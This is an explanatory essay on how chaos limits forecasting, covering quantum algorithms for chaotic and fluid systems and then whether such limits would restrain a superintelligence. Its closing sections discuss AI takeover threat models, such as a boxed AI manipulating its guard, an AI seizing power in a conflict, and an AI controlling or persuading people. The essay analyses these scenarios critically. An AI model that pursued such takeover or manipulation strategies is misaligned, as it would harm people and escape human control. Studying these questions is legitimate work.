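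To make the same forecast for a real ball, someone would have to measure its starting position in metres to about 700 decimal places. The quantum limit for a steel ball is about 17 decimal places, which is enough to predict 22 bounces. A quantum computer would save the player less than a second of calculation and would not extend the forecast past the 22nd bounce.

### The dispute over the cat map

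In *Quantum Computing of Classical Chaos*, Georgeot and Shepelyansky (2001) argued that quantum computers would have a large advantage even for chaotic systems as simple as the Arnold cat map. The map moves a point (*x*, *y*) in a square with sides of length 1 to (2*x* + *y*, *x* + *y*), dropping the whole-number part of each coordinate. Each step multiplies small errors by about 2.6, so the rounding in standard computer arithmetic, about one part in 10¹⁶, ruins a calculated path after 38 steps.

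Their quantum version puts the points on a grid. With a 128 by 128 grid, a circuit of 90 gates on 20 qubits moves all 16,384 points of a picture at once, because the points are in superposition. In their simulations, a picture run 200 steps forwards and 200 steps backwards returned almost unchanged, although every gate was slightly faulty. On the ordinary computer, the one-cell errors they introduced when the run reversed destroyed the picture after ten steps each way.

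In *Comment on "Stable Quantum Computation of Unstable Classical Chaos"*, Zalka objected that the comparison was unfair because Georgeot and Shepelyansky had compared a quantum calculation on the grid with an ordinary calculation of the continuous map, which is a harder task. On the grid, *x* and *y* are whole numbers, which an ordinary computer adds exactly. For example, the point (1, 0) moves to (2, 1), (5, 3), (13, 8), (34, 21), (89, 55) and then, after 128 is subtracted from both coordinates, to (105, 16), without any rounding.

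Diósi, in a comment of the same title, added that measuring the quantum computer gives only one random point of the final picture. An ordinary computer gets the same statistics by picking a random starting point and following its motion. He called the claimed advantage illusory.

Georgeot and Shepelyansky replied in *Efficient quantum computation of high harmonics of the Liouville density distribution* (2001). They accepted that random sampling reproduces the picture, but argued that a quantum Fourier transform could also reveal its finest stripes, for which every known ordinary method takes exponentially many steps. Maassen van den Brink answered in *Comments on 'Stable Quantum Computation of Unstable Classical Chaos'* that the stripes of the cat map follow a simple rule that an ordinary computer handles easily. For a more complicated map, he thought the quantum computer would show only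 their coarse features, leaving an advantage for a narrow set of questions at most. *Quantum computation of nonlinear maps* (2021) likewise concludes that ordinary computation is just as precise.

None of this affects how far ahead a forecast can reach. Georgeot and Shepelyansky themselves noted that an error in the last digit of a point's position still grows exponentially when a quantum computer simulates the point's motion.

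### Why turbulence is harder to compute

Turbulent flow takes far more computing than pinball because it has far more variables. Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number, Re, the ratio of the forces that keep the fluid moving to the friction inside it, which is low for dripping honey and high for wind. *An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage* (Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimate that, in a three-dimensional simulation that follows every eddy, the number of grid points grows as Re^2.25 and the number of time steps as Re^0.75, so the work grows as Re³.

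*Quantum simulation of a noisy classical nonlinear dynamics* (Bravyi, Manson-Sawko and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulating the lowest layer of the atmosphere requires a Reynolds number of about 10⁸, and that simulations of this kind had reached only 10⁴ by 2020. Ignoring constant factors, going from 10⁴ to 10⁸ raises the number of grid points from a billion to 10¹⁸ and multiplies the work by a trillion. The memory of a leading supercomputer is about a thousand times too small for such a grid.

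Weather models approximate small eddies instead of calculating them, and a computer that could calculate them might improve forecasts within the two-week limit. It would probably not extend the limit, because Selz and Craig found their limit by comparing forecasts from the same model, so model errors did not cause the forecasts to differ.

The state of sixty qubits has about 10¹⁸ amplitudes, one for every grid point. If a quantum computer stored the state of the air in them and simulated it forward in time, it would avoid the memory shortage and perhaps most of the computation.

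### Why nonlinear equations use up quantum states

The equations of fluid flow are hard to solve on a quantum computer because they are nonlinear. Moving air carries its own motion along, so the equations multiply the velocity by its rate of change from place to place. Quantum gates are linear, so no gate can square an unknown amplitude. *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Differential Equations via Pivot-Shifted Carleman Linearization* (2026) calls this mismatch the central obstacle in the field.

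Two copies of the state and a measurement can do what a gate cannot. Two qubits that are both in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ have the joint state

*a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩,

which already contains the squares. A gate that flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1 turns this into

*a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *b*²|10⟩ + *ab*|11⟩.

The next step is to measure the second qubit. If the result is 0, the first qubit is in a state proportional to *a*²|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩, as intended. If the result is 1, the attempt has failed and spoiled both copies.

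Leyton and Osborne (2008), in *A quantum algorithm to solve nonlinear differential equations*, built a step-by-step simulation on a similar principle. Each attempt uses up two copies of the current state and succeeds with probability of about ε²/2, where ε is a small number that depends on the equations. The computer needs about 16/ε² pairs to be confident of getting one copy of the next state. The no-cloning theorem prevents it from making more copies of a state it already has, so a simulation of *m* steps has to begin with about (16/ε²)ᵐ copies. Even with ε as large as 1, ten steps would take about a trillion copies.

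The amount of computation this method needs grows very slowly with the number of variables but exponentially with the simulated time. An ordinary computer's work grows much faster with the number of variables, because it must update each one, but not exponentially with the simulated time, because it can reread its stored numbers.

### Carleman linearization

A more economical approach uses a technique that the Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman published in 1932, the same one that Junyu Liu's group proposed for training neural networks. As a small example, consider a single variable *u* that starts at 1 and obeys

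d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + *Ru*².

The left side is the rate at which *u* changes. The first term on the right makes *u* decay, as friction does, and the second makes it grow. The number *R* measures the strength of the nonlinear term relative to the decay.

Each power of *u* becomes a new unknown with its own equation:

- d(*u*)/d*t* = −*u* + *Ru*²
- d(*u*²)/d*t* = −2*u*² + 2*Ru*³
- d(*u*³)/d*t* = −3*u*³ + 3*Ru*⁴

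Each equation is linear in these unknowns, and the accuracy depends on how many equations the programmer keeps. For *R* = 0.5, the exact value of *u* after one unit of time is 0.538. One equation gives 0.368, two give 0.484, three give 0.521 and four give 0.533. If *R* is greater than 1, the nonlinear term is larger than the linear term from the start. After a while, each additional equation makes a larger correction than the one before, and the method breaks down.

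Liu, Kolden and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient quantum algorithm for dissipative nonlinear differential equations*, turned this into a quantum algorithm for many variables. The general definition is

*R* = (*F*₂*u*₀ + *F*₀/*u*₀)/μ,

where *u*₀ is the size of the starting state, *F*₂ is the strength of the nonlinear terms, *F*₀ is the strength of any outside force, and μ is the slowest rate of decay. With 1,000 variables and powers up to the fourth, Carleman's technique produces about 10¹² linear equations, but their solution fits into the amplitudes of about 40 qubits. A descendant of HHL then solves the equations.

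If *R* is below 1, the required computation grows roughly with the square of the simulated time and only with a power of the logarithm of the number of variables. The solution also must not decay exponentially, so the system usually needs an outside force to sustain it. As with HHL, the user can read only summaries of the final state.

Liu and colleagues found that a model of the early spread of COVID-19 in a city of ten million people has *R* = 0.956 if vaccination is fast. The model has only a few variables, so a quantum computer would be useful only for a version with many connected cities. Turbulent flows have *R* far above 1. The method can sometimes work at such values. In a test on a simple one-dimensional flow with *R* of about 44, it became steadily more accurate as the researchers added higher powers, but the flow was gentle, with a Reynolds number of only 20.

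According to *Reduced basis algorithm for solving nonlinear differential equations on quantum computers* (2026), Hari Krovi later improved the algorithm by replacing its crude time-stepping method. But *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Differential Equations via Pivot-Shifted Carleman Linearization* notes that the guarantees still rest on restrictive assumptions.

*Quantum algorithm for nonlinear differential equations* (2020), by Seth Lloyd and others, describes a rival method in which many copies of a quantum state interact so that each responds to the average of the rest. Lloyd and his colleagues claim an exponential advantage for general nonlinear equations, but Liu and colleagues point out that the paper does not fully prove the method correct.

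### Why a fast simulator would break Helstrom's limit

Liu and colleagues also proved that no quantum algorithm can be efficient for every system in which *R* is at least √2. Their proof uses two variables that each obey the equation above. If *R* is √2 and both variables start at 1/√2, growth and decay balance, so neither changes. If one starts slightly higher and the other slightly lower, the first grows and the second shrinks.

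Suppose that someone had a cheap simulator for this system, which turns copies of the starting state into the state at a later time *T*. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A source produces either the balanced state or a slightly unbalanced one, and the two have an overlap of 0.999999. By Helstrom's limit, telling them apart reliably takes about a million copies.
2. The experimenter feeds the copies into the simulator, with *T* set to at most 6.6. (One unit of time is the time in which decay alone would shrink a variable to 37% of its size.) By then, one variable of the unbalanced state is at least twice as large as the other, so the overlap between the two possible results is at most 0.95.
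3. About 20 results are enough to tell these apart with the same reliability.
4. The 20 runs must together have used about a million copies, or 50,000 each. With fewer, the experimenter would have beaten Helstrom's limit.

If the original overlap differs from 1 by only 10⁻¹², the same separation takes up to 13.5 units of time, and each run needs at least 50 billion copies. Doubling the simulated time has multiplied the minimum number of copies by a million.

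An efficient simulator for all nonlinear equations would also make it possible to search a black box faster than the square-root limit allows. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that if quantum mechanics were nonlinear, a quantum computer could solve such search problems exponentially faster.

An ordinary computer stores each variable as digits, so it needs only one more digit for ten times more precision, whereas measuring an unknown amplitude ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many copies of the quantum state. A quantum computer could also store the variables as digits and run the ordinary calculation, but then it could no longer fit 10¹⁸ of them into 60 qubits.

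### From special examples to chaos

In *Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems*, Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues (2023) lowered the threshold for the worst case from √2 to 1, the point where the guarantee for Liu and colleagues' algorithm ends. They also connected the amount of computation needed to chaos, which drives nearby starting states apart just as the equation did with the unbalanced variables in the example. As a result, any algorithm that delivers the final state in its amplitudes needs exponentially more computation as the simulated time grows.

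The theorem assumes that the solutions don't grow exponentially and that the chaotic region surrounds the point where all variables are zero. The second condition matters because a quantum state encodes only the proportions between the variables. If the chaotic region has a radius of 1 and lies 100 units from zero, the quantum states for any two points in it have an overlap of at least 0.9998. A simulator could then be efficient without violating Helstrom's limit, but the user would need thousands of copies of its output to distinguish even the most different states.

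Whether a simulation is efficient depends on more than *R*. In an example with three variables, Lewis and colleagues turned a chaotic path into a smoothly decaying one by changing only the starting point. Their simulations indicate that Carleman's technique can handle the smooth path efficiently, but their theorem rules this out for the chaotic one.

*A time-marching quantum algorithm for simulation of the nonlinear Lorenz dynamics* (Koukoutsis, Vahala and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for Lorenz's three-equation model that seems to conflict with the theorem, because the number of copies it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But each step depends on a measurement giving the right result, as in the squaring example, so the chance that every step succeeds falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. Counting the copies used in failed runs should make the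 total grow exponentially again. Helstrom's limit applies here too, because Lorenz's paths wander between two wings, and with his usual settings the states at the centres of the wings have an overlap of about 0.67. Koukoutsis and colleagues tested the algorithm on an ordinary computer, which can easily handle three variables.

### Lower bounds for fluids

Nobody knows how to derive from the equations where the flow of a real fluid is chaotic or how large its Lyapunov exponents are there. In *Quantum lower bounds for simulating fluid dynamics*, Ameri, Carolan and colleagues (2026) also object that Lewis and colleagues' argument follows the separating paths only while they are close together, and doesn't prove that the later motion stays near this approximation. Ameri's group published rigorous bounds for two specific equations in March 2026.

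The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water. Some of its solutions are solitons, single humps that travel without changing shape, and taller ones travel faster. If the speeds of two solitons differ by a small amount *s*, the overlap of their starting states differs from 1 by an amount proportional to *s*², so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/*s*² copies of the starting state. After a time of about 1/*s*, the humps have moved clearly apart. A simulator that runs for a time *T* therefore needs on the order of *T*² copies in the worst case, which is a modest requirement.

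The other bound concerns the Euler equations, which describe an incompressible fluid with no internal friction. The proof starts with layers of fluid that slide past one another at different speeds. This flow stays the same if nothing disturbs it, but a slight disturbance grows exponentially. Ameri and colleagues had no exact formula for the disturbed flow, so they solved a simplified linear equation and proved a limit on how far the true flow could stray from its solution. They found that the number of copies a simulator needs grows at least as fast as e^(*cT*) for some constant *c* above zero.

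The bound is for the worst case and applies to flows that begin next to an unstable equilibrium, so flows that begin elsewhere may take less computation to simulate. The proof also covers the two flows only while they are still very similar, so it applies only to simulators whose error shrinks exponentially as *T* grows, and not to a simulator with a fixed error of 1%.

Real fluids also have friction. Ameri and colleagues expect a similar exponential bound for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, when the Reynolds number is high, but they have not proved it. Their bound also depends only on simulated time, whereas most researchers in the field are looking for a speed-up as the Reynolds number grows. They warn that if the exponential bound extends to fluids with friction, long simulations will probably be out of reach, no matter how much faster quantum computers can handle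 high Reynolds numbers.

### How large a speed-up could be

Jennings and colleagues, who work at the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that saving. They applied Carleman's technique to a model that treats a fluid as groups of particles that hop between grid points and collide. They counted the whole calculation, from loading the problem to reading out the result:

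| Task | Ordinary simulation | Quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, a property of the whole flow | Re^2.25 | About Re^1.94 |
| Two dimensions, drag on an object | Re^2.25 | About Re^2.31 |
| Three dimensions, a property of the whole flow | Re³ | At best Re^1.88 |

The quantum algorithm is slightly worse for drag because drag depends on the thin region next to the object's surface and is therefore harder to read out. For a property of the whole flow in two dimensions, the saving at a Reynolds number of 10,000 is a factor of about 18, far too little to make up for error-corrected gates that are more than 100,000 times slower than ordinary ones. In three dimensions, the upper limit on the saving at the same Reynolds number is a factor of 32,000, but the two-dimensional simulations fell well short of their upper limit.

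Carleman's technique also stopped working above a Reynolds number of around 100 in one dimension and at least ten times that in two, because adding higher powers made the error larger. Jennings and colleagues expect the threshold to be higher still in three dimensions, but the flow over an airliner's wing has a Reynolds number in the tens of millions. These limits apply to one family of algorithms, and a different approach might do better.

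### Averages instead of single paths

Some statistical properties of a turbulent flow hardly depend on its exact starting state. Two flows that start almost alike soon differ in every eddy, but they divide their energy between large and small eddies in the same way. Ameri and colleagues point out that their bound does not rule out an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating such properties, and they cite work by Bravyi and colleagues as a step in that direction.

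Bravyi and colleagues study systems in which random noise affects both the starting state and the motion. Their example of why noise helps is a rigid pendulum balanced upside down. Without noise, the slightest difference in its starting position decides which way it falls. With noise, two almost identical starting positions lead to almost the same average motion. Simulating the average therefore doesn't make similar states diverge, so the argument from Helstrom's limit doesn't apply.

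Their algorithm calculates the average of a variable, or of a product of a few variables, over all possible noise. The computation it needs grows slowly with the number of variables and polynomially with the simulated time, even when *R* is far above 1. But it is also multiplied by e^(*CS*), where *C* is a constant and *S* is half the sum, over all variables, of the square of each variable's average starting value divided by its uncertainty.

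Suppose ten variables have nonzero starting values and *C* is 1. If the uncertainty in each value is as large as the value itself, *S* is 5 and the amount of computation rises by a factor of about 150. If each value is known to within 10%, *S* is 500 and the factor is about 10²¹⁷. The algorithm is fast only when the starting state is poorly known, so it is too slow to use with the precise measurements that a long forecast requires.

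Bravyi and colleagues also proved that the general problem is as hard as any in BQP, so ordinary computers probably cannot match the algorithm in every case. But the proof uses linear systems, so it does not show that a turbulent flow would be hard for ordinary computers. *Quantum algorithms for stochastic nonlinear differential equations* (2026) later simulated a turbulent flow with 220 variables on an ordinary computer and reported that the quantum method could recover averages accurately without a drastic increase in computation.

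Forecasting centres already handle uncertain starting data by running 50 forecasts and averaging them, and a quantum computer might one day do this for much more detailed models. Beyond the prediction horizon, though, the forecasts have spread across all the states the system can reach, so their average hardly depends on the starting data.

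## Whether limits on prediction limit what a superintelligence can do

Forecasts of a chaotic system soon fail, whether they come from an ordinary computer or a quantum one. How much this would restrain a superintelligence depends on how often it needs such forecasts to get what it wants.

### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson's case for low ceilings has four steps:

1. Many skills depend on predicting what will follow from each possible choice.
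2. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until no intelligence can predict the outcome.
3. Skills that depend on such predictions therefore have low ceilings.
4. At those skills, a superintelligence cannot be far ahead of people.

They accept that machines could do much better than people at many other tasks. Their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, the best machine has been better than the best person since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine could beat a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

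The argument works best against a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In this story, a system locked in a box says something to its guard, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, setting off a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow. The chain ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. The plan needs an accurate forecast at every step, and Heninger and Johnson call the idea ridiculous, though they add that few people's worries rest on it.

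They think chaos is also relevant to more common worries about AI. If people are already close to the best possible performance at many skills that matter in a conflict, an AI that tried to seize power would have less of an advantage. If nobody can simulate a particular person accurately, an AI could not test thousands of arguments on a simulated copy to find the one that persuades them.

Chaos might also make it harder to build AI by copying the brain. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances inside them, a coarse model may not behave like the brain, and a more detailed one could need far more computing power. Estimates collected by AI Impacts run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. Models of whole neurons need about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and models that track the random motion of molecules need the most. This problem matters less than it did in 2023, because companies have since built very capable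 AI systems without copying a brain. Critics add that chaos can't give a brain any useful ability that a random number generator couldn't, since nobody can rely on what chaos will produce.

### Long plans and short tasks

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They hold that greater intelligence helps most with tasks of medium length. Forecast errors grow with time until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. An AI would therefore make an excellent engineer but would have little advantage over a human as a chief executive. They conclude that people who use AI for short-term tasks could compete with an AI that makes long-term plans.

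Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

These figures only weakly support the argument. The heads of large companies presumably make more far-reaching decisions than the heads of small ones, yet they score twice as far above the mean, and almost as well as lawyers. The scores also cover only the human range.

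AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains over longer horizons, but adds that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. If chief executives also need charisma, companies may accept lower test scores to get it, which would explain the Swedish data. Heninger and Johnson doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

### Avoiding chaos and correcting course

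Skilled people often succeed without long forecasts. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. The ball rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger sees this as support for his argument, because the players have to avoid what they cannot predict. Critics draw the opposite conclusion, because a player who never loses control can keep scoring until they are tired, even though the ball's path may be unpredictable after a dozen or so bounces.

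Engineers avoid chaos too, by running trains on tracks and keeping traffic flowing smoothly. AI Impacts notes that any intelligent planner has a reason to make the world less chaotic, since predictable surroundings make planning easier.

A player who can't avoid chaos may be able to correct for it. Suppose that on Heninger's table with three disks, where errors grow about fivefold with each bounce, a player can measure and adjust the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre as it moves. Left alone, an error of that size grows to 0.5 mm after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three. A player who corrects the ball after every second bounce can therefore keep it within about 2.5 mm of its course indefinitely. Steering the ball through 1,000 bounces this way requires repeated measurements of its position in metres to only four decimal places, while predicting the same 1,000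 bounces in advance requires about 700.

Speed and precision can partly replace each other. A player with atomic precision could leave the ball alone for about 11 bounces, while one with a poorer camera would have to act after every bounce. In both cases, the player loses about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5) of information about the ball's position with each bounce and has to replace them with new observations.

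An agent can make corrections only if it can keep watching and acting. The boxed AI in the story can do neither after its one remark, so it has to rely on a forecast.

### Steering with small pushes

In a chaotic system, a small push can have a large effect. Moving the pinball by one micrometre changes its position six bounces later by about 1.6 cm. But a player can predict where the push will send the ball only if they already know its position with an error much smaller than a micrometre. Similarly, a butterfly that could set off a tornado could just as easily prevent one, and nobody can work out which it will do.

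In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use this sensitivity without a long forecast. A chaotic system occasionally comes close to a state or cycle that would repeat forever if undisturbed. With their method, one waits for this to happen, then holds the system there with tiny adjustments.

For example, a simple model of an insect population predicts next year's population as *rx*(1 − *x*), where *x* is this year's population and *r* measures how fast the insects multiply. Both populations are fractions of the largest possible. For *r* = 3.9, the population changes chaotically from year to year. A population of exactly 0.7436 would stay the same, but any small deviation from it nearly doubles each year and changes sign.

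Suppose the population reaches 0.7446, which is 0.001 too high. If nobody intervenes, it will be 0.0019 too low next year. But if a farmer raises *r* to 3.91 for one year by providing slightly more food, the population will land within 0.0001 of the target. The farmer has to predict only one year ahead and change *r* by less than 0.3%.

However, the farmer can hold the population only at a level where it could stay unchanged without adjustments. With adjustments this small, the farmer may have to wait hundreds of years for the population to come close enough to that level, and if a storm then moves it too far away, the farmer faces another long wait. Larger adjustments shorten the wait but cost more.

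Machine learning can supply the short forecasts that such control needs. SciTechDaily reports that researchers trained a virtual replica of a chaotic electronic circuit and used its predictions to control the circuit. The weather is much harder to control. People can influence it slightly by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts notes that controlling it would require daily adjustments.

### Averages and rivals

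An agent can also profit from events that it cannot predict individually. A casino expects to keep 2.7% of every bet on a roulette wheel with 37 numbers. It cannot predict any individual spin, but over 10,000 one-euro bets on red or black it expects to win about €270, and its chance of losing money is about 0.35%.

Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable, but note that in some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. Markets are also hard to predict, because traders who discover a pattern act on it and so remove it.

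Even strict limits on prediction can leave room for a decisive advantage, because an agent in a contest only needs to do better than its rivals. A player who can predict eight bounces, for example, will usually beat one who can predict three.

Critics also point out that the four steps apply to people as well as machines. Chaos limits people too, yet they have travelled to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, Heninger and Johnson would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. Continuing scientific progress suggests that people haven't.

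### Quantum randomness and the returns to intelligence

An article in The Conversation makes the much stronger argument that the laws of physics rule out a runaway AI. According to the article, solving problems requires anticipating the future, which quantum theory makes partly random. A growing intelligence would therefore reach a point where its predictions could not improve, and it would stop becoming more intelligent.

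Even if physics limits how accurate predictions can be, that limit may lie far above human performance. An AI takeover also would not require predicting individual quantum events. In a gram of radium, about 37 billion atoms decay each second. Nobody can predict which atom will decay next, but the number of decays per second is predictable to within about five parts in a million. The article is right that an AI could not use extremely accurate long-range weather forecasts to outwit people, but human conquerors never had such forecasts either. It ends by recommending caution, because people know too little about the universe and AI to rule out the danger.

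Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that chaos limits prediction but still expects AI to change the world enormously. He writes that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. The horizon formula supports this claim.

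He treats this as one of several limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with slow experiments, missing data, the laws and habits of human societies, and the laws of physics. He thinks a superintelligence would not transform the world within days, but he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

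The balance between these factors varies from task to task.

### Forecasting rain a year ahead

Chaos is the main limit on predicting whether it will rain in Shanghai on a particular day next year. If errors double every day, extending a two-week forecast to a year would take starting data about 10¹⁰⁵ times more precise. If Lorenz was right that forecasts have a fixed horizon, no finite precision would be enough.

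The best possible forecast is therefore a probability based on past weather at that time of year and adjusted for slow changes such as global warming. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains why such a probability can be reliable. He imagines a supercomputer that starts from measurements of every molecule in the atmosphere, as precise as quantum mechanics allows, and gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a date next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23% probability, because that figure already averages over a huge number of possible histories.

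A quantum computer might make this probability slightly more accurate by simulating small eddies that climate models only approximate, but the forecast would still be a probability. A superintelligence that needed a dry day could keep several dates open and choose one a few days beforehand.

### Designing a drug

A drug designer does not need to predict the path of any single molecule. A 100-milligram dose of aspirin contains about 3 × 10²⁰ molecules, and its effect depends on their average behaviour.

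Amodei thinks the main limits are poor data, the slowness of living things and the complexity of the body's chemistry. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years, partly because of regulation.

Greater intelligence could still help a great deal. Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. The example shows that good ideas can come late, but the tenfold figure is Amodei's guess.

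A quantum computer could help chemists choose drug candidates by calculating how strongly they bind to their targets, but researchers would still have to test the drugs in people. Learning whether a drug is safe after five years of use takes five years, unless researchers find a reliable early sign.

### Winning a war game

In a war game, chance and hidden information limit how far ahead either side can plan. An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will on average lose only one round in three, however intelligent the other player is.

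This defence works only if the other player cannot see the move in time. A robot at the University of Tokyo wins every round of rock-paper-scissors without predicting the person's move. It films their hand at high speed and forms the winning shape within milliseconds.

Elaborate plans many moves deep may be of little use in an unpredictable world, as Barak and Edelman expect, but small advantages accumulate. Suppose two sides fight 101 independent engagements and the side that wins more of them wins the game. A side with a 55% chance of winning each engagement wins the game about 84% of the time. With 1,001 engagements, it wins more than 99.9% of the time.

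The calculation assumes that the chance of winning an engagement stays the same, but in a real game that chance depends heavily on resources. Even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, and a superintelligent commander with few troops could lose for the same reason.

A quantum computer would add little here. Without a better understanding of the game, it could speed up the search through possible moves at most quadratically, and its slow gates would cancel that gain. It also could not calculate what the opponent has hidden.

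### Predicting one person's choices

Many human choices are easy to predict. Aaronson wrote a simple program that asked people to press either of two keys in any order they liked, and guessed each press from patterns in the earlier ones. It was right about 70% of the time. In an experiment he discusses, researchers used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons someone would press, but with only about 60% accuracy. He imagines a machine that predicts what most people will eat for dinner, which films they will watch and which socks they will wear, but repeatedly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives. For everyday habits, the main limit is how much the machine knows about the person.

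Predicting everything a brain does is much harder. According to AI Impacts, small differences in neuron activity typically grow substantially in less than a second, so even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon stop matching the original in detail. Heninger and Johnson suspect that rules of thumb predict people better than a detailed simulation would, much as climate records predict the weather more than two weeks ahead better than weather models do. However, a copy that differs in detail may still make the same choice. For example, someone who drinks coffee every morning will probably do so whichever neurons fire first.

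Aaronson asks whether the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from copying a brain accurately enough to predict a person's decisions. If decisions depend only on features such as the strength of the connections between neurons, a future scanner might record them without harming the brain, but if decisions also depend on quantum states, measuring those states would change them. Nobody yet knows how much detail a copy would need, and Aaronson leaves the question to neuroscience.

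A quantum computer would not get around this problem. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another device, but it destroys the original. Even a perfect copy of a person could choose differently from that person because of random quantum events.

Randomness of this kind would still let a machine calculate the probability of each choice, as physicists do for the decay of a radioactive atom. Aaronson explores a stronger possibility, in which nobody could know even the probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. This would require quantum states, which he calls freebits, that have survived since the early universe without passing through anything a machine could have measured. A freebit might affect whether a channel in a neuron opens, and the brain's activity might then amplify the effect into a decision.

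Aaronson also says the idea would fail if the amplification took a year rather than seconds, if the states left other traces that a machine could read, or if the states all came from sources that a machine could have measured beforehand. He remains sceptical of the idea himself and does not think the brain is a quantum computer.

AI Impacts notes that humans might be controllable even if they are not predictable. A persuader can watch how someone reacts and adjust, or send one message to a million people and rely on the average response. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since adults often struggle to talk a child into giving up a toy. Heninger and Johnson suggest looking at how far the most capable human brainwashers have succeeded, but they had not yet done so.
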